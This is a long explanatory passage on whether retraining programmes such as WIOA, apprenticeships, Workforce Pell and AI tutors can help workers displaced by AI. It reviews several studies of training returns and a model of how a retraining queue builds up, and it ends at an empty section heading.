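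AI assistance can also reduce what the new occupation pays. If a beginner with an assistant is nearly as good as a veteran, employers have less reason to pay the 12 to 20 per cent premium that Kambourov and Manovskii found for five years' experience. Switching then costs workers less partly because they give up a smaller premium, but they also have a smaller one to earn in the new occupation. Other displaced workers can use the same tools, so there will be more applicants for each opening. An employer whose AI system can answer customers without help, as IKEA's does for routine calls, also needs fewer beginners.

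Early results do not suggest that trainees can move easily into AI-intensive work. Those who aimed for such occupations gained 29 per cent less than AI-exposed workers who took more general training, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025).

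## How workers from AI-exposed jobs have fared after training

Benjamin Hyman, the economist behind the TAA lottery study, wrote *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* with Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph. They used Labor Department records of people who trained under WIOA and found large pay gains for workers from exposed jobs. The first version also reported that people who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29 per cent less, but they have since revised the paper. Jacobs and Canedy (2026) used the same records and concluded that WIOA rarely moved people into work that was harder to automate. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers counted different people and made different comparisons.

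### Trainees and jobseekers who did not train

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues started with almost 1.7 million spells of training between 2012 and 2023. They needed each person's occupation before and after the course, but only 22 per cent of spells had complete records of both, and they ended up with about 108,000 spells. They matched each trainee with someone who had received only job search assistance, had left the programme in the same year, and had come from the same broad group of occupations and the same fifth of the AI exposure scores. Among the people who met these conditions, they chose the one most similar in age, sex, education, location and other details.

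The matching did not use past pay, so past pay could be used to check the matches. In the nine months before the programme, trainees and their matches earned within $100 a quarter of each other on average, which suggests that both had been through much the same Ashenfelter dip, the fall in earnings that often comes before people enter training. Caseworkers also decide who gets a course, which adds some chance to the selection. But a caseworker may pick the applicants most likely to succeed, and 30 per cent of the trainees from exposed jobs were already working when they joined, compared with 20 per cent of their matches.

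The exposure score dates from 2017, when researchers asked people to rate how well machine learning could do the tasks in each occupation. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues classed occupations scoring above the median as highly exposed. Among trainees in the most exposed fifth, the most common previous jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. In the least exposed fifth, they were freight mover, forklift driver and packer. The table shows the August 2025 estimates, in 2010 dollars, for the nine months after people left the programme.

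| Trainees | Quarterly pay before | Extra quarterly pay compared with matches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From highly exposed jobs | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed jobs | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming for highly exposed jobs | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aiming for less exposed jobs | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

The 29 per cent penalty compares everyone who aimed for an exposed job ($1,039) with everyone who had come from one ($1,466), so someone who left one office job and trained for another is in both groups. Comparing the last two rows is more natural and gives a penalty of 54 per cent. Even that doesn't isolate the effect of aiming for an exposed job, because people who did so had earned about $2,200 more a quarter beforehand and may have had less room to gain.

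All four gains are large for this field. People from exposed jobs gained almost $6,000 a year, compared with an average of roughly $1,000 in the trials that Roodman and Massenkoff pooled. Part of the difference arises because those trials measured the effect of offering a training place, which some people turn down. The rest could reflect better results in recent years, or differences between trainees and their matches that don't appear in the records. Andersson and colleagues made a similar comparison for 1999 to 2005 and found no clear gain for displaced workers who trained.

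The estimates also leave out pay lost during the programme, because Hyman, Lahey and colleagues had no earnings figures for that time. Trainees from exposed jobs spent an average of five quarters in the programme, and their matches spent three. If a trainee earned nothing in the two extra quarters instead of her old pay of $10,900 a quarter, she would lose $21,800. At a gain of $1,466 a quarter, she would need nearly four years to recover it.

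### The revised estimate

The later version of *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, covers 1.9 million training spells up to 2024. Workers from highly exposed jobs gained about $900 a quarter before 2020 and $2,900 a quarter from 2022 to 2024, while those from less exposed jobs gained a lot throughout. The later version is a better guide than the first, which gave a single average for years in which the gain tripled. A gain of $2,900 a quarter would let the trainee in the example recover her lost pay in just under two years.

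In 2025 the economists linked the high recent returns mainly to employers struggling to fill vacancies. They now attribute the rise for exposed workers mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a lesser extent, to more courses in skills that complement AI. They have also dropped the 29 per cent penalty from the abstract.

Training away from AI looks more attractive under the new explanation, that the gains came from changing to a different kind of work, than under the old one, that they came from a hiring boom. Gains from a boom would shrink when it ended, whatever people had studied, but gains from changing work could last longer if the new work keeps its advantage.

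### The AI Retrainability Index

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well the people who leave them do in more exposed work. For each route from an old occupation to a new one, their AI Retrainability Index multiplies two numbers:

score for a route = change in AI exposure × pay gain, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Both numbers compare trainees with their matches. The rescaling sets the worst pay result on any route to 0 and the best to 1. An occupation's score combines all the routes out of it.

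Suppose the worst route cut pay by 20 per cent compared with the matches and the best raised it by 60 per cent. A paralegal who moves to work half a unit more exposed and earns 20 per cent more, halfway between the worst and best results, scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A nursing assistant who qualifies as a registered nurse and earns 60 per cent more in an equally exposed job scores 0 × 1, or zero. A customer service representative who becomes a truck driver, in work one unit less exposed, and earns 20 per cent more scores −1 × 0.5, or −0.5. If he had earned 60 per cent more, he would have scored −1.

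A low rank therefore means that people left for less exposed work, not that training failed. The better that work paid, the lower the score. A positive score also doesn't guarantee a raise. If the paralegal's pay had fallen by 10 per cent compared with her match's, she would still have scored slightly above zero.

Only three of the 23 broad occupational groups scored above zero: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts, design and media. Health support came 20th, although its nursing assistants often gained by becoming registered nurses. Office and administrative support came 22nd, and its customer service representatives tended to become truck drivers and movers. Legal work came first, but its trainees may still be exposed to AI. Paralegals, the largest group of them, moved into jobs such as insurance claims clerk, which the economists presume machines could do.

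The 2025 version also estimated that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations were "AI retrainable", meaning that their trainees, on average, did at least as well as their matches on both pay and the move towards exposed work. Karen Ni called the share "surprisingly high" in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* (2025). But if training had no effect, a trainee would have about an even chance of beating the match on each measure, and about a one-in-four chance of beating it on both if the two were unrelated. Among people from highly exposed jobs, 26 to 28 per cent passed both tests, as did 21 to 23 per cent of their occupations. These results are weak evidence that training made them better at AI-intensive work.

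### Twenty-three million records, few of them of trainees

Jacobs and Canedy studied all completed spells in the programme, about 23 million, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Only about 5 per cent included formal training. The rest involved lighter help, such as counselling and job matching. Among people whose jobs before and after were recorded, 45 per cent returned to the same industry and 27 per cent to the same occupation.

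Their Retrainability Index scores each person's own change:

index = ½ × change in pay − ¼ × change in routine mental tasks − ¼ × change in routine manual tasks

Each part runs from −1 to 1. Routine tasks, such as checking forms or feeding a machine, follow set rules, and computers and industrial robots have been taking them over for decades. Someone who returns to the same job at the same pay scores zero. Slightly higher pay in that job makes the score positive, so a worker can score above zero without moving to work that is less exposed to automation.

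The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 61 per cent of trainees had a positive score, against 58 per cent of people who did not train. Over three-quarters of trainees earned more than before, but only 29 per cent moved to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks and 39 per cent to jobs with fewer routine mental ones. Jacobs and Canedy call the 39 per cent a slight improvement on the 22 per cent among people who did not train, though a gap of 17 percentage points is large.

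These figures make the index look more reliable for comparing trainees with non-trainees than it is. Jacobs and Canedy redrew the weights at random 500 times. Judging by the average result, the two groups swapped places in the ranking in about seven of every ten draws. When they measured routine work by industry instead of occupation, the order never changed. They warn that rankings of so few groups are unstable.

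They also don't attribute all of the trainees' rise in pay to training. Trainees had been earning about half as much as people who didn't get courses, and part of the rise was probably recovery from an Ashenfelter dip, the temporary fall in earnings that often precedes training. The same catch-up probably explains why people came out ahead more often in low-wage Alabama (67 per cent) than in New York (46 per cent), and less often the more education they had. That is a bad sign for office workers with degrees who lose well-paid jobs to AI. Another is that the share who came out ahead fell from 65 per cent among people in their early twenties to 47 per cent among those aged 60 to 64.

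Apprenticeships had one of the best records. About 71 per cent of apprentices and of people on courses customised for particular employers came out ahead, compared with 59 per cent of people on ordinary occupational courses. The figure for short job-readiness courses was 73 per cent, but it is based on fewer than 60 people with usable records. Although apprentices came out ahead more often than people on ordinary courses, their average pay gain was smaller, and their work was on average no less routine than before. Employers choose their apprentices before training starts, so some of the success is due to selection. When Jacobs and Canedy matched apprentices with similar participants, the apprentices' higher success rate appeared to remain, but they don't claim that the apprenticeships caused it.

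### Why the studies read differently

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues compared trainees with other jobseekers, while the main results of Jacobs and Canedy compare people with their own past. Suppose a trainee's pay rises from $10,000 to $10,100 a quarter, while a matched jobseeker who had the same old job ends up earning $7,200. The first method would give a return to training of $2,900 a quarter, and the second would show a gain of only $100.

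The returns to training that Hyman, Lahey and colleagues estimate for exposed workers peaked in 2022 to 2024. Jacobs and Canedy, however, found that the share of people who came out ahead fell from 65 per cent in 2020 to 48 per cent in 2023, the lowest in their data. The results may differ because people from exposed jobs who didn't train were finding it harder to get back to their old pay. The return to training would then rise even if trainees did no better than earlier trainees had, and a trainee could gain a lot relative to people who didn't train and still be no better off than before the layoff.

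The researchers also disagreed about how to measure the threat from machines. Jacobs and Canedy rejected AI exposure as a measure because it does not show whether AI replaces workers or makes them more valuable, it is highest in well-paid jobs that WIOA participants seldom get, and AI had hardly affected the labour market before 2023. They concede that someone who moves to less routine work may become more exposed to AI. AI exposure and routineness overlap for office work, since Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found that their main exposure score rises with routine mental tasks. The two measures differ most for manual work. A call-centre worker who takes a job packing boxes moves from the most exposed fifth of occupations to the least exposed, but may gain nothing on the routineness measure because she has swapped routine mental work for routine manual work.

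The conclusions depend most on who is in the sample. The 45 per cent who returned to their old industry were mostly people who received no training. Their outcomes show that counselling and job listings, which aren't meant to change the kind of work people do, have little effect on it. Trainees did move into different work. Truck driving became their most common occupation after the programme, at 16 per cent, and registered and practical nursing together accounted for another 10 per cent. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues likewise found that only a small share of trainees stayed in their old occupation.

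Together, the studies suggest that WIOA courses helped the people who took them more than the programme helped participants overall. The overall result was weak partly because so few people were trained.

### What the records leave out

Both studies have very short follow-up periods, of three and four quarters. The Ohio college students were still behind the workers they were matched with at that point, and TAA's gains took a decade to fade. A gain of $2,900 a quarter could therefore grow, or it could disappear once other jobseekers caught up, and nine months of pay is too short a period to show how long a course's skills keep their value.

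Missing occupation codes affect both studies, but Jacobs and Canedy's much more. Only about 1 per cent of their records had codes for the jobs both before and after training, compared with 22 per cent of the training spells Hyman, Lahey and colleagues started with. In Hyman, Lahey and colleagues' study, trainees with and without codes looked broadly similar, though those with codes were more likely to be displaced workers. Jacobs and Canedy think local offices that keep good records probably also run better programmes. They also had to leave out people with no earnings after the programme, which inflates their results. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues got almost the same estimates when they included people who earned nothing in some quarters.

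Neither set of records shows why people lost their jobs. Ni told the Harvard Gazette that the cause could be anything, such as a regional office shutting down. An office clerk who trained in 2016 could usually still look for clerical work if the course didn't lead to a new job, an option that someone whose occupation AI is eliminating doesn't have. The trainees also earned about $40,000 a year on average, so the results are weak evidence of how lawyers or engineers would fare. The trainees most resemble the clerical workers whom Manning and colleagues judged poorly placed to cope with losing a job.

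### Towards AI-intensive work or away from it

For those workers, the evidence favours training for less exposed jobs. People who aimed for such jobs gained more than twice as much as those who did not, and the revised paper attributes most of the recent improvement to moves into less exposed work. Ni reached the same conclusion in 2025, though cautiously, because the quality and content of courses vary so much between training centres.

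The gains may come more from the particular jobs people trained for than from avoiding AI. Truck driving and nursing both require a licence, and both have kept hiring. Licensing keeps out unqualified people, which tends to support pay whether or not AI can do the work. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues suggest this explanation for nursing assistants who became registered nurses. A low exposure score also offers limited protection. Truck driving ranks in the second-lowest fifth, but new drivers could still lose work if self-driving trucks became common.

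It is also hard to say which jobs are less exposed to AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven sets of exposure scores and finds that they differ markedly. When the scores are averaged, jobs with above-median pay and below-median exposure are most common in physical work, followed by work that involves helping people and work that involves investigation. These jobs suit some people better than others. A 58-year-old secretary, for example, may not be able to start lifting freight. In the 2025 study, the trainees from highly exposed jobs were 40 years old on average, and 57 per cent were women.

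Another weakness of the 2017 score used in the 2025 study is that it varies little between occupations. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of this research, shows that the score is similarly high for every broad group of occupations, while later measures put office, business and computing work near the top. Among the trainees' old occupations, the score averaged 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so many jobs just above the median must have almost the same score as jobs just below it. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues found the same pattern with other cut-offs, which suggests that their result doesn't depend on using the median, but this doesn't address the weakness of the score itself.

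The case for training towards AI is harder to judge because hardly anyone in these records did it in the usual sense. In the 2025 study, "AI-intensive" means a high exposure score, so a cashier who trained as an office clerk would count. The 29 per cent penalty describes people who trained for exposed jobs, often long before employers had tools that could do the work. It is very weak evidence about a bookkeeper who learns to supervise accounting software. People aiming for exposed jobs still earned $1,039 a quarter more than their matches, so the training apparently had some value.

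*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) argues against retraining displaced workers as software engineers and in favor of teaching them to use AI in work that draws on what they already know. A former paralegal who understands contracts can spot a clause that an AI system has invented, and a former financial analyst can check the assumptions in an AI-built valuation. Its argument is that people can learn the tools quickly, whereas knowledge of contracts takes years to acquire. That is plausible, and this training would spare workers some of the pay they lose when they change occupations. But the paper did not track anyone who made such a move, so its claim that these workers will find new jobs faster and stay in them longer is only a prediction. It also leaves open how many of these workers an employer would need. If one paralegal with an AI system can do the work of five, the other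 four gain little from learning to use it.

Training towards AI probably makes most sense for people who still have a job. A New York Fed survey cited by Harvard Gazette found that firms adopting AI were more often retraining staff than laying them off, and an employer that pays for such training usually has work in mind for the person. WIOA's records can't show how those workers fare. For people who have already been laid off, Jacobs and Canedy recommend apprenticeships and partnerships with employers. These make choosing between the two directions less risky because workers can see the job before training for it.

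## Whether training can expand as fast as displacement

WIOA's courses may help the people who take them, but few displaced workers do. In the year to June 2025, the programme for displaced workers served 187,108 people and paid to train 37,119 of them, according to the Department of Labor's *Program Year (PY) 2024 Participants Served Among Core WIOA Programs*. About 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025, so the programme trained roughly one person for every thirty who lost such jobs. WIOA's programme for other adults, most of them on low incomes, trained another 109,506 people.

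The number of people trained has been falling. *Navigating Public Job Training* (Deming, Gable and colleagues, 2023) estimated that WIOA training vouchers reached about 220,000 people in the 2019 programme year and cost less than $500 million, about a fiftieth of what the government spent on Pell grants, which help low- and moderate-income students pay for college. In 2024–25 the two main programmes trained about 147,000 people, though the real fall is a little smaller because the 2019 count also includes some special grants for displaced workers. The 1962 retraining act trained an average of about 190,000 people a year over its first decade, when the labour force was roughly half its present size.

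Some states could train more people with the money they have by spending less of it on career services such as counselling. Nationally, about 60 per cent of WIOA's spending on adult services goes to career services and 40 per cent to training, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Thirteen states spend more than 80 per cent on career services, while five spend more than 70 per cent on training. But shifting money to training would leave less for counselling, which raised earnings within 30 months in the trial of WIOA's predecessor, while the offer of training money did not.

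The vouchers are also spread very thinly. Deming and colleagues counted about 75,000 eligible courses at more than 7,000 providers, and estimated that the average course enrols three WIOA students a year, worth about $6,000 in total to the provider. Most courses could probably take three more students. But no college will hire an instructor or equip a workshop for $6,000, so the current system gives providers little reason to build *training capacity*, the number of displaced workers they can prepare for and move into new work each year.

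### How many would enrol

A shortage of places can't be the whole explanation, because few displaced workers go looking for a course. Minaya and colleagues found that 9 per cent of workers who lost their jobs in Ohio's mass layoffs between 2002 and 2009 later enrolled at a public college, but only about 1 per cent of the workers enrolled because of the layoff. Among manufacturing workers the figure was 2.5 per cent, and the lowest-paid third of a manufacturing firm's staff were more than three times as likely to enrol in response as the highest-paid third. Living near more public colleges did not affect how likely workers were to respond.

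The Ohio figures leave out for-profit colleges, which seem to draw students away from public ones. A national study that Minaya and colleagues cite included them and found about three extra enrolments at two-year colleges for every hundred workers laid off. Some of those students may not have lost a job themselves.

Based on the Ohio figures, a million extra layoffs would send about 10,000 more people to public colleges, which could easily absorb them. Places would run short only if the government also made study affordable. TAA did that, and 25 to 45 per cent of eligible workers enrolled. If the same share of today's 1.1 million displaced workers wanted a course each year, they would need 275,000 to 500,000 places, seven to thirteen times as many as WIOA now gives displaced workers.

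### A queue for new work

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Argentina and the Inter-American Development Bank, models what happens when layoffs occur faster than the system can return people to work in *Too fast to adjust* (2026). His model fixes how much work AI eventually takes over and varies only how quickly that happens.

Adoption follows an S-curve: slow at first, fastest at the halfway point, then slow again. The share of the workforce displaced each year is

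i × κ × a × (1 − a)

where i is the share of work that AI eventually automates, a is the fraction of that share already automated, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the speed. Levy Yeyati sets i at 35 per cent and starts with a tenth of it already done. With κ at 0.3, going from 10 to 90 per cent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years, and displacement peaks at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year. For an American workforce of about 170 million, that is 4.5 million people. With κ at 1, the same stretch takes 4.4 years and the peak is nearly 15 million. The total number displaced is the same in both cases.

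Displaced workers then join a queue to retrain and find new work. The number who get through in a year is

Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is capacity, and ρ (rho) is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. Suppose Z is one million people a year and ρ is 1, so that an uncrowded worker takes a year on average. Dividing the queue by the number of completions gives the average time to new work, if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up.

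| People in the queue | Completions in a year | Average time to new work |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 95,000 | Just over 1 year |
| 500,000 | 393,000 | 1.3 years |
| 1 million | 632,000 | 1.6 years |
| 3 million | 950,000 | 3.2 years |
| 10 million | Almost 1 million | 10 years |

Almost everyone moves through training at their own pace when the queue is short, but once it is long, additional people hardly raise completions. Adding 100,000 people to a queue of 500,000 produces about 58,000 more completions a year, while adding them to a queue of 3 million produces fewer than 5,000 and lengthens everyone's wait by about a month.

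In the model, workers in the queue occasionally get the chance to leave the labour force for good, usually by retiring or going on disability benefits, and they take it if it is worth more to them than continuing. Faster adoption makes continuing less attractive because the wait is longer and because so many people finish training at about the same time that they push down pay in the jobs they move to.

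Levy Yeyati's main comparison sets capacity at 2.6 per cent of the workforce a year, the peak rate of displacement in the slow transition. Shortening the transition from 14.6 to 4.4 years then raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labour force from 8 to 26 per cent. In a workforce the size of America's, that would be nearly 10 million more people, even though AI ends up doing the same amount of work.

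### What the result depends on

The 8 per cent is an input to the model, not a prediction. It comes from a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced Americans, and counts those who had left the labour force after working again or drawing unemployment benefits. The survey recorded each person's status only once, so it can't show whether they had left for good. Levy Yeyati adjusted the model until the slow transition gave the same figure. He estimated how strongly exit responds to a longer wait from evidence on extended unemployment benefits, assuming that a quarter of the people who stop looking for work never come back. The rise to 26 per cent is therefore based on behaviour in much milder conditions.

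Capacity matters more, and nobody has measured it. If it were half the reference level, 24 per cent of displaced workers would leave even in the slow transition, and 45 per cent in the fast one. The reference level of 4.5 million Americans a year is about 120 times the number of displaced workers WIOA trains. That figure isn't absurd, because it covers every route back to work, and most displaced workers find jobs without a course. But this makes it doubtful that the queue describes training at all. Classrooms and instructors can plausibly reach capacity as the formula assumes, but people who apply for jobs without training are limited by the number of vacancies, which more training places would not increase.

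The size of the problem also depends on how much work is automated. Levy Yeyati estimates that AI must still raise labour productivity by 12 per cent for the faster transition to be worth its costs to workers if only earnings count, or by 7.2 per cent if the free time of people who leave work has some value. These figures assume that 35 per cent of work is automated. The lower threshold falls to 3.8 per cent if 25 per cent is automated and rises to 9.9 per cent if 45 per cent is. For comparison, he draws on 2024 OECD estimates that imply gains of between 4 and 9 per cent over ten years. AI has improved so much since then that the gains could well be larger, but more capable AI would probably also automate more work, which would raise the threshold.

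Doubling capacity beforehand cuts the threshold from 7.2 to 3.4 per cent. If capacity instead grows by 5 per cent a year, the threshold falls only to 6.5 per cent. In the fast transition, displacement peaks a little over two years after the start. Capacity would be only about 12 per cent larger by then, but the peak is more than three times as high as in the slow transition.

The model also gives a reason for the public to pay. At the peak of the slow transition, each extra worker laid off costs the others in the queue 1.29 years of average earnings, or roughly $95,000 at the pay levels in Levy Yeyati's data. Five years later the cost is 0.46 years. The employer pays none of it, so a firm may dismiss people at the peak even when waiting would be better for the country. Doubling capacity would reduce the cost at the peak to 0.31 years of earnings. This estimate holds pay in the new jobs fixed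 and counts only the effects of crowding, so it is a sign that the cost is large rather than a precise measure.

### When helping some jobseekers sets back others

Displaced workers can also reduce each other's chances when they apply for the same jobs. Levy Yeyati cites a 2013 French experiment by Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, which offered intensive job search help to young graduates who had been unemployed for at least six months. The economists varied the share of eligible jobseekers offered help across local areas, then chose who got the offer by lot within each area. They could then compare jobseekers who got no offer in areas where many others did with jobseekers in areas where nobody did.

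Jobseekers who got help were more likely to find stable work at first. But part of their gain came from taking jobs that jobseekers without help would otherwise have got, particularly where jobs were scarce.

Suppose a town has 100 jobseekers and 40 vacancies, and a counsellor helps half of the jobseekers. Without the counsellor, each half would have filled 20 vacancies. With the counsellor, the helped half fill 26 and the others 14. An evaluator comparing the two halves would conclude that help raised the chance of getting a job by 24 percentage points, although 40 people get jobs either way.

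Jacobs raised the same doubt about sector programmes, and trials that randomly assign applicants in one city can't resolve it. The loss to other job seekers is probably slight when a programme trains 200 people in New York, but it would be harder to ignore if a government used those trials to justify training half a million people a year. The French programme offered only help with job search, and courses for hard-to-fill jobs should do other job seekers less harm. Still, if there were too few openings, more training places would only leave people waiting for jobs instead of courses.

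### What the places would cost

The table gives a rough idea of the spending needed if displaced workers enrolled at TAA's rates and each place cost $13,000, about the average in the trials that Roodman and Massenkoff pooled.

| | People displaced in a year | People who would train | Cost of the courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent layoffs from long-held jobs | 1.1 million | 275,000 to 500,000 | $3.6 billion to $6.4 billion |
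| Peak of the 14.6-year transition | 4.5 million | 1.1 million to 2 million | $15 billion to $26 billion |
| Peak of the 4.4-year transition | 15 million | 3.7 million to 6.7 million | $48 billion to $87 billion |

At the current rate of layoffs, even the table's high estimate is about a quarter of what the government spends on Pell grants, so money need not be the obstacle. The slow transition could cost as much as the whole Pell programme. Income support on TAA's scale, about $15,000 a year for each trainee, would more than double the bill for a year-long course. The table also holds the price of training constant, but a rush to hire instructors would raise it.

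Philanthropy can't pay for training places on this scale. The largest private effort is RAISE US, a non-profit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb launched in June. It started with more than $500 million and partnerships with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. By late October, commitments had passed $735 million, towards a goal of $1 billion over several years (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*).

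A billion dollars would buy about 77,000 training places at $13,000 each, roughly half as many as WIOA's two main adult programmes fill in a year. RAISE US doesn't plan to spend it all on places. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes pilots of new training models, support for people between jobs and incentives for companies to retrain and redeploy staff. RAISE US intends to judge them by whether workers get and keep good jobs, then expand what works with states and employers.

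That makes it more useful as an experiment than as a source of training places, and it is close to what Roodman and Massenkoff recommend. Work Shift reports that they think programmes such as Year Up and Per Scholas "can contribute to a crash response to AI disruption", although attempts to copy sector programmes have often failed. The risk is that the results would come too late. In Levy Yeyati's fast transition, layoffs would peak before a trial started at the outset could measure trainees' earnings two years after they finished.

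### Training by employers

American employers already train far more people than the government does. They have the equipment and instructors, and they know which jobs they need to fill. A firm that retrains its own staff also keeps them out of the queue, which is why RAISE US wants to change corporate incentives.

France has shown that employer-based training can grow quickly. According to Work Shift, a paper by Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser who now advises RAISE US, describes reforms that more than doubled the number of French apprentices, to one million, in five years. The government paid a large subsidy for each apprentice and set up industry councils, and most of the growth came through higher education. The same increase relative to the labour force would add more than 2.5 million apprentices in the United States. Few other expansions come close to the numbers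 in the table.

But the comparison makes employer training look like a better remedy for displacement than it is. Apprenticeships that are part of a degree mainly serve young people, and a 50-year-old claims clerk needs an employer willing to take on a beginner that age. Lipson also warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, much as a subsidy for keeping staff would pay for jobs that were never at risk.

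The bigger weakness of apprenticeships is that their number depends on hiring. An apprentice is an employee, so firms that are cutting staff will offer fewer places just as more people need them. Colleges, by contrast, tend to fill their classrooms in a slump.

### Shorter courses and Pell grants

Since July, Pell grants have covered some job-training courses shorter than the previous minimum of 15 weeks and 600 hours. The new grants, called Workforce Pell, could become much larger than WIOA because they draw on a far bigger programme.

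Workforce Pell has started slowly. Only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply by the time the scheme opened (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). By the end of August the government had approved two courses, for emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana, and dozens more were waiting (Hollingsworth, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*). The waiting courses train truck drivers, welders, electrical line workers and IT support technicians, among others.

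Part of the delay comes from rules meant to keep out bad courses. To qualify for the grants, a course must have run for at least a year, at least 70 per cent of its students must finish, and at least 70 per cent of its graduates must find work. The rules are sensible given how poorly many short courses have done, but they prevent a college from using the grants for a new course set up in response to a sudden wave of layoffs.

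After the Great Recession, the federal government gave community colleges about $2 billion to build training programmes for displaced workers and other adults. JFF, an American non-profit that works on training and employment, concluded from that experience that staff can usually find a way to set up one new programme, but that expanding it takes changes to the rules on course approval, accreditation and student aid. A few states made such changes, for instance by letting more adults start college-level work without taking remedial classes first.

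Expanding training quickly can also lower its quality, because the easiest courses to add are short and cheap, and many lead to poorly paid jobs. Deming and colleagues found that medical assistant courses were the most common on WIOA's lists, and that people who took them earned less than $24,000 a year afterwards. For the bookkeeper on $60,000, such a course would add a training place but make up little of her lost pay.

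The grants also don't cover the largest cost, the income workers lose while they train. Hollingsworth describes a 26-year-old bartender in North Carolina who took an eight-week nursing assistant course. The registration fee was $255, but she also had to pay for a background check, scrubs, a stethoscope and a state exam, and she halved her working hours to attend. Pell grants also depend on family income, so a displaced worker whose recent tax return shows a good salary may get little at first.

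### AI tutors

AI could help expand training by doing some of the teaching. The best test so far involves Per Scholas, the sector programme that trains people for IT jobs. Per Scholas and the American Institutes for Research (AIR) worked with the University of Memphis to build a tutoring system that gives learners practice problems for an IT support certificate, adapts to what they know and offers hints. They then tested it in a randomised trial with 2,543 learners in 134 classes.

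AIR's *Intelligent Tutoring Increases Workforce Certification Rates by 25%* (2026) reports that learners with access to an intelligent tutor were 25 per cent more likely to earn their certificate within a month of the end of the course. They were no more likely to finish the course or to earn additional certificates. If 40 learners in a class of 100 would otherwise have earned a certificate in that time, the tutor would raise the number to 50 without an extra instructor.

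Per Scholas reports that nearly half of the learners never used the tutor. Those who did typically used it six times for about 22 minutes each, or a little over two hours in total. If access did nothing for non-users, the whole gain came from that practice, and the effect on users was almost twice the average. Per Scholas and AIR concluded that getting people to use such a tool takes as much design work as designing the tool itself, because learners and staff tend to stick with what they know.

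Work on the tutor began in 2022, and current AI models can explain and mark far more than practice problems for one exam. A newer tutor might let each instructor teach more people, or let displaced workers learn at home around a job. The trial tested neither, and AIR had not yet published its results on employment and pay. A certificate brings someone closer to a job, but Levy Yeyati counts a completion only when the person has new work. Even a 25 per cent rise in capacity would be small next to a peak of displacement more than three times as high.

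Per Scholas and AIR are now applying what they learned to AI tools for career coaching and job placement. These tools could matter more for the public system, since most of WIOA's adult money goes to career services. If software did part of that work as well as counsellors do, states could move the savings into courses.

AI tutors will probably expand capacity most in subjects that can be taught on a screen, such as IT support, bookkeeping and office software. Jobs in those fields are also among those AI is most likely to take over. Trainee nurses need supervised time with patients, and trainee truck drivers need supervised time behind the wheel, so AI tutors can help least with the courses that have moved the most WIOA trainees into less exposed work.

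## Whether there will be jobs to retrain for

Retraining helps displaced workers only if employers would rather hire a person than use a machine for the new job. Most of the evidence comes from shocks in which many employers still needed people, because a robot that welded car bodies could not also nurse patients or drive a truck. Advanced AI may be able to do both the old job and the new one, in which case better courses and more training places would help very little. Some economists expect this, while others expect new kinds of work to absorb people, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

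### How new work has replaced old work

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe how automation displaces people from tasks that machines learn to do, while new tasks bring people back. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, fewer new tasks, and slower productivity growth. New tasks had offset automation earlier, but this effect was weakening well before today's AI systems arrived.

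Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, measured how many people do new work by comparing what Americans wrote about their jobs in census surveys with the dates when the Census Bureau added each job title to its official list. The Bureau added "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018, for instance. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 per cent of workers held a job whose title had appeared since 1970. They earned about 2 per cent more than similar people in older jobs in the same occupation, industry and county, and almost 4 per cent more if the job came from a new technology. The premium was about 5 per cent for titles added between 2000 and 2018, but had disappeared for those added in the 1970s, probably because more people had learned the skills.

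This helps people who can get into new work early, but they are rarely the people who lose long-held jobs. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work, and those aged 55 to 64 were the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people who had only finished high school. Among workers without four years of college, more than 40 per cent of new work in 1950 was in factory or clerical jobs. That share has since fallen below a quarter, and more of their new work is now in health and personal services, which usually pay less.

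Jobs with new titles also took almost half a century to grow to 18.3 per cent of the workforce, a rate of about 0.4 per cent of the workforce a year. In the slower of Levy Yeyati's two transitions, displacement peaks at 2.6 per cent a year. Existing occupations can grow too, so new kinds of job need not replace every lost one, but at that rate they would not have replaced the lost jobs fast enough on their own.

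Governments may be able to speed up the creation of new work. Autor and colleagues trace some new work to the factories the United States built during the Second World War, and MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* concludes from this that public policy can drive the creation of new work. If so, creating demand for new skills may help displaced workers as much as teaching those skills.

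### When AI can learn the new jobs too

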